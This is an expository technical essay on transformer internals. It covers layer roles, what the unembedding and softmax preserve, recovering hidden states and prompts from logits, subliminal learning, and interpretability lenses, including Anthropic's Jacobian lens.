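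The scores from layer 20 may also be too uncertain, in which case the software lets the run continue. Those scores then come from the middle of a forward pass, and the stopping rule uses them, but no later layer does. Even when the model does stop at layer 20, its state there can have a use that an ordinary final hidden state never has. If the next token needs all 40 layers, attention in the upper 20 will need keys and values for the earlier position, which the model never computed. The software has to supply them somehow, for instance by computing them from the layer-20 state.

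The example is more realistic for some models and tokens than for others. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* reports that successive generations of models have become less suited to early exit. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers tend to predict frequent tokens and that later layers revise most of these predictions. Models need fewer layers to predict function words than content words or recalled facts, so an exit at layer 20 might produce a correct "of" followed by the wrong city.

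Researchers differ, usually without comment, on whether the sampler is part of the transformer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a transformer as a function from strings to single tokens, $\Sigma^*\to\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives the decoder an output function that maps the last hidden vector directly to a token, and treats the whole sequence of tokens as the output. On these definitions, the transformer itself chooses the token, and any scores computed along the way are intermediate results. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), however, defines the transformer's output as probabilities and treats token selection as a separate step called decoding. On this definition, only the softmax separates the logits from the output.

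None of these definitions is mistaken. A mathematician studying which problems a model can solve by writing out steps has to include the writing in the system, while a researcher studying the model's uncertainty has to draw the boundary before random sampling. Baker and colleagues, who use "internal state" as a neutral term, also allow a much wider boundary, one that includes the body or parts of the environment in a cognitive system. If the system is the whole loop that writes an answer, even visible reasoning tokens are internal until the answer is complete.

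Counting the sampler as part of the system makes the logits internal by position and by use, but the sampler still only uses them to pick an index. Identifying the process that uses a state is therefore more informative than calling the state internal, because that process is the same wherever the system's boundary is set.

### Whether the layers have a boundary of their own

If a network's layers fell into distinct parts with different functions, we would not have to choose where the output begins. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer, one at a time, so that the residual stream passed unchanged over the gap, and in separate runs they swapped pairs of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

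Removing a middle layer did little damage, and swapping two did even less, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer, and they write that it depends on the current token alone. This can be only approximately true, because the first layer's attention step can already use information from earlier tokens. The boundary between the network's input and its internal states may therefore be unclear too.

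The evidence about the last layer is less consistent. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. An earlier deletion experiment, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely increased the prediction error, so the last layer in such models is hardly a separate output stage.

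Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference, based on these results and on measurements of 16 models in five families. Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text. Layers from about the middle of the network onward turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers remove what no longer helps the prediction.

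Several measurements support the order of these stages. One used a linear probe to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. When Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding to the same middle layers, the resulting predictions were still very uncertain. Feed-forward units that strongly promote particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. After that, units that suppress tokens outnumber them. Running a block of five layers twice made the final prediction more certain if the block came from the second half of the network.

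Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate and say that one layer may contain several stages and that individual tokens may take different paths. Their largest model had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and their method bears directly on use. They ran a text through the model and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream, then ran it again with one layer skipped. If $c^{\ell}$ is the contribution of a later layer $\ell$ in the normal run and $\bar c^{\,\ell}$ its contribution after the skip, the effect is

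$$\frac{\lVert c^{\ell}-\bar c^{\,\ell}\rVert}{\lVert c^{\ell}\rVert}$$

A value near zero means the later layer did almost the same thing when the earlier layer was skipped. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and measured only the positions after it.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network made almost no difference to later tokens, except for some layers at the very top, even though the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the current token. Near the halfway point, layers also began to add much less relative to the size of the residual stream, and they switched from mostly erasing what was there to strengthening it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the current prediction and does not compute results for reuse.

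This is the best evidence so far for a boundary that nobody designed. The reported effect is the maximum over positions and prompts, not the average, which makes a value close to zero harder to dismiss. But the main results come from ten school mathematics problems, with further checks on other Llama and Qwen models. The experiment also doesn't show that the upper half of the key-value cache is unused. Skipping a late layer removes only what that layer added to the residual stream, so the keys and values computed above it still carry information from the lower layers.

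An engineer can build a boundary into a network. *DeepThink* (2026), a conceptual design, separates a core that updates the same state repeatedly from an output stage made of ordinary layers and a prediction head, so the loop ends at a definite place. But the builder chooses how many ordinary layers the output stage has, and the number may be zero, in which case the core's last state goes directly to the head.

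### Whether the last layers already belong to the output

In an ordinary transformer, one could count the last few layers as output machinery along with the unembedding. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) does something similar. It leaves the last two layers out of its map of a model's attention on the grounds that attention there reflects output formation rather than reasoning, though its main result does not depend on the omission. If the proposal is right, hidden states should become less useful for other purposes once the output stage begins, at a fairly stable depth.

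Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on usefulness in *Layer by Layer*. They used the hidden states at each layer as embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and scored them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten tasks sort texts into classes, such as the intent behind a bank customer's question, and nine compare the meanings of sentences. The rest involve clustering, reranking search results and identifying matching pairs. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the older BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

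In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper in the same line of work with the same number of tasks, had reported a gain of at least 2%. Luck could explain the smallest gains, because the best of two dozen layers will usually beat any one fixed layer by a little, but it is less likely to explain a gain of 16%.

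Later results are more mixed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that scores on tasks from the same benchmark mostly rise from the early to the middle layers, then dip and recover near the top. *ReverseEOL* (2026) finds that, for sentence similarity, the last layer is consistently worse than the best one, but the second-to-last layer is the best or close to it. The prompting methods it tests ask for a sentence's meaning in one word, so predicting the next token already amounts to summarising the sentence, which may explain why such late layers do well. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes typically perform best on an intermediate layer, but they perform about as well on the last.

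Skean and colleagues also compared five vision models, and their results suggest that the decline at the end comes from training rather than depth. In four of the models (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), image recognition accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which did best at an intermediate layer. AIM is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues take autoregression, the prediction of each piece from the ones before it, to be the driving factor. But autoregression can hardly be the whole explanation, because BERT, which is trained to fill in masked words, also did better before its last layer, while BEiT, which is trained in a similar way on masked images, did not.

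Embedding models fit the same pattern. Their product is a vector from the last layer, so training targets the final hidden state directly, and that state is no longer hidden if supervision is the criterion. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) kept one last-layer vector for each input and varied which layer supplied additional vectors for individual tokens. With one Qwen model, layer 20 of 28 scored 80.16 and the last layer scored 80.10. With jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer scored 89.40 and beat every intermediate layer by more than 2.5 points. The test is mild because every comparison included the last-layer vector, but it shows no sign that a final stage makes the state less useful for other purposes.

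The proposal is therefore partly right. The last layers of a model trained to predict the next token specialise in that prediction, and Anthropic's researchers saw a similar late switch to the next token in Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. But it is hard to say where the specialisation starts. In a model with 40 layers, it would start at about layer 20 based on the results of Csordás and colleagues, near layer 34 based on the peak of token-promoting units, at layer 39 based on the practice of leaving out two layers, and at layer 40 based on the sentence-similarity results. Excluding every layer that mainly serves the current prediction would rule out half the network, including many of the middle-layer states that researchers usually call internal representations. A rule that excludes only the last layer or two is simpler, but it is based more on convenience than on any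 break in the computation.

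## What the unembedding keeps and what it discards

The unembedding seems the most natural place to draw the line between a model's layers and its output, because it converts a vector whose entries have no names into scores that each belong to a token. In a typical language model, this conversion loses no information. The normalisation just before it discards a little, and much more is lost afterwards when someone keeps only the highest scores or the chosen token.

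### The hidden state in other coordinates

Write $h$ for the normalised final hidden state and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. Then

$$z = W_U h$$

Each logit is one linear equation in the entries of $h$. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 such equations for 1,600 unknowns. If 1,600 of them are independent, the matrix has full rank and the equations have exactly one solution:

$$h=(W_U^{\top}W_U)^{-1}W_U^{\top}z$$

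Here $W_U^{\top}$ is $W_U$ with its rows and columns swapped. In the toy model the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the logits are (2, −1, 1), so

$$W_U^{\top}W_U=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_U^{\top}z=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The logits of A and B are the two entries of $h$, and the logit of C is always their sum, so it adds no information. The toy model can therefore never produce the logits (2, −1, 5), and its possible logit vectors form a plane in three-dimensional space. GPT-2's logit vectors likewise lie in a 1,600-dimensional subspace of a 50,257-dimensional space. The logit vector is much longer than the hidden state, but it contains the same information in a highly redundant form.

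### Working back from the probabilities

The softmax does discard something. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels in the division. Only the differences between logits survive:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=z_i-z_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot h$$

The toy model's probabilities for A, B and C, which are 0.705, 0.035 and 0.259 to three decimal places, are enough to recover $h$. For A and C, the logarithm of the probability ratio is about 1 and the rows differ by (0, −1), so the second entry of $h$ is −1. For B and C, the logarithm is about −2 and the rows differ by (−1, 0), so the first entry is 2.

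*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson et al., 2025) proves the general version. If $h$ has $d$ entries, the logarithms of $d$ such ratios equal a fixed matrix times $h$. When that matrix has an inverse, $d+1$ probabilities therefore determine the hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would mean around 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities. Someone who does not know the unembedding can still compute the ratios, but can recover the hidden state only up to an unknown linear transformation.

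The hidden state cannot be recovered from the probabilities if some change to it raises every logit by the same amount. If C's row were (0.5, 0.5), for example, moving $h$ from (2, −1) to (3, 0) would change the logits from (2, −1, 0.5) to (3, 0, 1.5) and leave the probabilities unchanged. The unembedding would still have full rank, so the two states could be distinguished from the logits but not from the probabilities. But a difference that changes no probability cannot affect the choice of token, and there is no later layer to use it.

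Near-failures cause more trouble in practice because they turn small rounding errors into large errors in the recovered state. Even in the toy model, rounding the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.26 gives a first entry of 1.87 instead of 2. Nazir and colleagues got better results from $d+100$ randomly chosen tokens than from the first $d$ tokens of the vocabulary, probably because some of those first $d$ tokens had nearly dependent rows.

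Before the unembedding, normalisation removes mainly the length of the vector. The common root-mean-square version divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, so (2, −1) and (4, −2) both become about (1.26, −0.63). An older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries, so that average is lost too. Both versions include a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and leaves a faint trace of the original length. Length matters in the middle of the network because it determines how far a later addition can turn the vector, but after the final layer there are no more additions.

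In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use this recovery to identify models. Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, and the unembedding stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse that differs for every model. They took log-probabilities from four open models, undid the unembedding, and checked whether the result had the length that normalisation imposes. The model that had produced the output always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude, even against an earlier version of the same model. So the recovery also works with real models and ordinary rounding.

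### The softmax bottleneck

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes how the redundancy of the logits limits the distributions a model can produce. A model's logits can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible text and one column for every token. Since each row comes from a hidden state with $d$ entries, the table has at most $d$ independent rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that a table of the true log-probabilities of natural language would have far more, because the likely next word varies so much with context. For example, "north" is likely to precede "korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. If the true table has more than $d+1$ independent rows, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one text, however good its layers are.

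A linear map from 1,600 numbers to 50,257 can preserve its whole input, but it cannot produce most combinations of output values. If the toy model had a fourth token, D, with the row (1, −1), A's row would lie exactly halfway between C's and D's. A's logit would then always be the average of theirs, so no hidden state could make A more probable than both.

This seems to be less of a problem in real models than one might fear. In the example, moving A's row out to (2, 0) would solve it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with well-placed rows, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability for any vocabulary size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most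 likely tokens.

Godey and Artzi find a greater loss in training. The error signal travels backward through the same matrix, from one number per token down to $d$ numbers, and this does lose information. When C comes next in the original toy model, the derivatives for the logits are about (0.71, 0.04, −0.74). About 84% of this vector's length lies along (1, 1, −1), a direction in which changes to the hidden state cannot move the logits. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95–99%. This supports the earlier distinction between a target and a correction, since training gives each logit its own target, while the layers below receive only a small part of that signal.

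### Where the loss sets in

Suppose the toy model outputs only its highest score, a logit of 2 for A. The first entry of $h$ must then be 2. The second could be −1 or −50, but it can't be above 0, or C would have scored higher. If the model outputs only that A is the most probable token, we know only that the second entry is no greater than zero and no greater than the first. If a sampler drew A at random, we can't rule out any hidden state, because every hidden state gives A some probability. A single GPT-2 token can carry at most $\log_2 50{,}257\approx 15.6$ bits of information.

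Providers that return scores often return the 20 highest. As equations, 20 scores are very few for a hidden state with thousands of entries, although it also helps to know that every other token scored lower. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, found that the missing scores are predictable in one respect. Sorted from highest to lowest, a model's logits closely follow

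$$z_{(r)}\approx\mu-\alpha\ln r$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are two fitted numbers. From 500 exact logits and these two numbers, they rebuilt the ranked probabilities almost perfectly, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.008, where 0 means that two distributions are identical. However, the formula gives the score of the 700th token without revealing which token is 700th. If a text's topic affects the lower scores, it probably does so mainly through which tokens rank where, and truncation removes exactly that.

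The theorem that processing cannot add information, called the data-processing inequality, covers this whole chain, because every step computes its result from the previous step alone, possibly with some added randomness. For any property $Z$,

$$I(Z;\text{token})\le I(Z;p)\le I(Z;z)\le I(Z;h)$$

Anyone who has the normalised final hidden state $h$ can compute the full logit vector $z$, so $h$ contains all the information in $z$. Because this step is reversible, one can also recover $h$ from $z$, so the two vectors contain the same information.

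Two states can carry the same information and still differ in how useful they are. The hidden unit in the exclusive-or network added no information about the answer, but the output unit could not have computed the answer without it. Any measure of usable information therefore has to specify what will use the information.

A linear probe can read anything from the logits that it can read from the hidden state. If a probe on the hidden state computes $a\cdot h$, a probe on the logits with weights $b=W_U(W_U^{\top}W_U)^{-1}a$ gives the same reading. In the toy model, for instance, the two hidden entries differ by 3, and so do the logits of A and B. The two probes may still perform differently in an experiment, because a probe on 50,257 logits has many more weights to fit than one on 1,600 hidden entries.

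Nazir and colleagues ran a small test of how much the form of the input matters, training a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. Their method gives this network the $d$ log-ratios, which are a linear recoding of the hidden state, while an older method gives it the full-length vector of scores cut into pieces. For a single generation step, the two inputs are equivalent in theory. With Llama 2 Chat, their method recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly, against 17.0% for the older method. With the base version of Llama 2, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%, so the advantage of the more readable form is not consistent.

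### The whole prompt in every layer

The same reasoning applies to the layers before the unembedding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost certainly lead to different hidden states at the last token. (A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.) The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, smooth functions throughout the network, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary training steps.

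The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts as a function of the network's weights. Because all the components are smooth in a strong sense, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, which random weights have probability zero of landing in. Constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. A training step cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume, so the result still holds after training. Someone could still choose weights that give two prompts the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

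Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They found none at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at a single layer. It works through the positions in order, trying tokens until one produces the observed state. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at all positions, and no efficient method yet exists that uses only the last one.

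The theorem is about exact real numbers, which computers do not store. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, but specifying a text of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can take about 170,000 bits. Some long texts must therefore share the same stored state at the last position, even if nobody ever finds a pair.

For prompts of moderate length, though, every layer seems to contain the complete prompt, and so will the logits, apart from whatever normalisation removes. Each of these states therefore contains everything that anyone could work out from the prompt, including whether it has an even number of vowels, but no one would say on those grounds that the tenth layer represents the number of vowels. As the earlier result about linguistic properties suggested, we cannot single out a layer just by the information it contains. Nikolaou and colleagues also point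 out that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. Sutter and colleagues had to assume distinct hidden states for their proof about unrestricted alignment maps, and this theorem makes that assumption look realistic.

### How much a few logits reveal

Researchers therefore have to compare the two sides of the unembedding by what a simple reader can extract from each. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple did this in *What do your logits know?*, using three models that take images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object, such as a blue cylinder. Some images were photographs, and the others were computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours, sizes and materials. They also blurred some images or added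 noise, which often made the models switch from "yes" to "no".

Fedzechkina and colleagues then trained linear probes on three kinds of input from the step that produces the answer. One probe used the hidden state at the best layer. Another used a "trajectory", the scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer according to the tuned lens, which converts hidden states into provisional logits. The rest used the final logits of a fixed set of $k$ tokens, those with the highest scores anywhere in the training data. To imitate what a customer of a commercial model might see, they also kept only the 20 highest scores for each answer and replaced all others with the lowest of those 20.

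The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B. The question always mentioned the object's shape but was never about the background objects or, in the last column, people.

| What the probe reads | Shape of the object (accuracy, chance 0.33) | Number of background objects (average error, baseline 2.00) | Person in the photograph (accuracy, chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
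| Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.37 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| About 80 final logits | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| About 600 final logits (530 for photographs) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, with only 20 visible per answer | 0.62 | 1.59 | 0.58 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information except some about the noise, which affects the answer. About 80 logits are enough to identify the shape almost perfectly, and they also contain a good deal of information that nobody asked for. The other two models show the same pattern. Probes beat chance on the object's colour, size and material whether or not the question mentioned them, even when they read only the logits for the different spellings of "yes" and "no". They did better on attributes that the question mentioned. Extracting this information would not take many queries,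 since 100 were enough to beat chance and performance levelled off at around 5,000.

A linear probe on the trajectory detected people with an accuracy of 0.69, and a small convolutional network reached 0.90 on the same data. The result of comparing the trajectory with an equal number of logits therefore also depends in part on the choice of probe.

Linear algebra guarantees that the best linear probe on all the logits is as good as the best one on the normalised final hidden state. The experiment shows how few logits are needed. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state with one token's row of the unembedding matrix, so 80 logits give 80 measurements of a vector with thousands of entries. Measurements along 80 random directions might work just as well, in which case the top tokens would have no special role.

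Finding the number of background objects in the logits does not show that the model used it. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that such attributes did not in practice change the probability of "yes", so for this answer they fail Harding's test for use in both the hidden states and the logits. However, if the user then asks how many objects there are, the model can still attend to the keys and values from its middle layers, but not to the earlier logits.

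### Logits without a target

The logits in these experiments belong to real tokens, but Cloud and colleagues (2025), in their work on what they call subliminal learning, devised an experiment with logits that stand for nothing. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 logits, ten for the digits and three spare. Kitkana and Arora trained one copy, the teacher, on real digits and scored only its ten digit logits. A second copy, the student, started from the same random weights. They gave it only images of random noise and trained it only to match the teacher's probabilities over the three spare logits.

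The student never received a digit or a label in training, but it classified real digits correctly 55% of the time, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The spare logits depend on the same hidden layers as the digit logits, so the teacher's training on digits changed the spare logits too. The student learned to imitate those changes from the same starting point, which changed its own hidden layers in a slightly similar way. On average, its training steps were almost at right angles to the steps that would have improved its digit recognition, but 78% of them had some component in that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy dropped to 10%, even though the student still matched the spare logits just as well.

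That last result limits what one can say about the logits themselves, because two students can match the teacher's spare logits equally well while only one recognises digits. The outcome also depends on which of the student's parameters training adjusts. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student learns almost nothing about digits if training changes only the constants added to each unit and leaves the weight matrices alone. The spare logits for one noise image contain nothing about any digit, since the image shows none. They carry information about the teacher's weights, spread over thousands of images, and Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies only to a student that starts out close to the teacher. The spare logits are outputs by position, but the teacher's training set no target for them, so by the criterion of supervision they are as hidden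 as the 512 units below them.

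## Reading middle layers in the vocabulary of the output

The unembedding turns a hidden state into one score per token. All of a transformer's hidden states have the same length, so a researcher can apply the unembedding halfway up the network and get a ranked list of tokens that the model itself never computes. With some corrections to the method, these lists often include words for things that the model is using but is not about to output. For example, when a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lists from its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

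This "spider" is as internal as anything in a network by position, access, use and supervision. But researchers recognise it only because the output vocabulary has a word for it. So the middle layers may contain unfinished versions of the output, or intermediate results that the vocabulary happens to have words for.

### Three lenses

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the simplest method, the logit lens, in 2020. It treats a middle-layer state as if it were the final one:

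$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

The formula leaves out everything that later layers would add, as an early exit does. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes the idea behind it as iterative inference, in which each layer slightly updates a latent prediction of the next token, so the lens decodes the prediction as it stands at that layer.

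The logit lens works only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose the toy model's state a few layers earlier was (−1, 2), and the remaining layers swap its two entries by adding (3, −3). Applying the unembedding to the earlier state gives logits of −1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the lens ranks B first, although the model goes on to favour A. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B.

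That paper's own method, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell}+b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on a sample of text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. In the toy model, fitting would find the matrix that swaps the entries, and the lens would put A first. In GPT-Neo, the tuned lens produced sensible predictions at much earlier layers, and they were closer to those of the final layer.

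Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how much the $i$th number of a final hidden state changes when the $j$th number of a middle-layer state increases by a tiny amount. Gurnee and colleagues compute this table for the effect of position $t$ on the final state at every position $s$ from $t$ onward, and then take the average:

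$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{x;\;t\le s}\;\frac{\partial h_s^L(x)}{\partial h_t^\ell(x)},\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

$L$ is the last layer and $x$ is a prompt. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. These prompts are unrelated to the text that a researcher examines later, so effects peculiar to one context tend to cancel out, leaving the general tendency of a state to make the model write a given token, now or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer sometimes added noise. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it that token's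 J-lens vector.

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a matrix, but they can give very different readings when those layers compute something new. Suppose a number $a$ in the middle layers is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others. The later layers use $a$ as the score for "spider", and they set the score for "eight" to 1 if $a$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A line fitted to these texts has a slope of 1 for both words, so a fitted lens reads the spider state as "eight" as strongly as "spider". The J-lens uses the derivative, which is also 1 for "spider". But the derivative for "eight" is 0 at both $a=0$ and $a=1$, because a tiny change in $a$ does not cross the threshold, so the J-lens reads the spider state only as "spider".

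Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. He argues that regression picks up associations that later layers have yet to compute, while an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation.

Gurnee and colleagues saw the effect in practice. For one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward (layers are numbered by percentage of depth). They also built six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, which appears in neither the text nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked this concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two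 of them, where it was applied to the state at a full stop or line break and the next token reveals little about the concept.

In the lowest third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. A good tuned-lens score at every depth therefore doesn't prove that every layer contains a prediction about the text being processed.

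### Words that stay in the middle layers

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could produce practically any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all the states that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such state, and its remainder is the difference between the two. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in hidden states than the same number of random directions did.

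To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors of the two tokens side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Multiplying $h$ by the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each vector in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", $h'$ contains 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". The part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

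They first asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, then name it in one word. They swapped the model's choice for another item from the same category that was not among its ten most probable answers, and counted the swap as a success if the new item reached the top five.

For comparison, they derived a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space component and a remainder, rescaled both to the same size, and repeated the swap with each.

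A second task used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that matched the new intermediate step became the most probable. The concept vectors again came from averages over other prompts.

| What Gurnee and colleagues swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
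| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component had most of the effect, though it accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and typically 10–15% in the two-step questions. Even the rest of the vector seems to have worked mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

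The naming results partly follow from how Gurnee and colleagues made the vectors. They derived the J-lens vectors from their average effect on what the model writes, and the task was to write the word. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the directions with that effect. The results for two-step questions are harder to explain this way, because the swapped word is not the one the model has to write. In the spider example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On a separate set of 50 such questions, random swaps within a category succeeded in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

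The vector for "spider" might also contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would directly insert part of the new answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

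They also looked for content unrelated to the text the model was writing. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the final layers it listed "edly", the token the model had to write next. On such tasks, the target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. However, just mentioning it worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the instruction may contribute little to the effect.

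When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens recovered the intermediate results in order. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list at around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, was the only number the model wrote, and it reached the top only in the final layers.

Across ordinary text, the top J-lens tokens hardly ever matched the model's next token in the early layers. The match rate rose slowly through the middle layers and steeply near the end. Gurnee and colleagues place the band of layers with persistent, abstract contents between about layer 38 and layer 92. They call the layers above it "motor" layers, by analogy with the parts of the nervous system that control movement.

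### What other researchers found

Nanda finds the main scientific claim convincing. He concludes that models have what he calls a working memory for intermediate variables within a forward pass, and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. He has no strong opinion on the comparison with human consciousness. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss that comparison in commentaries that Anthropic collected with his.

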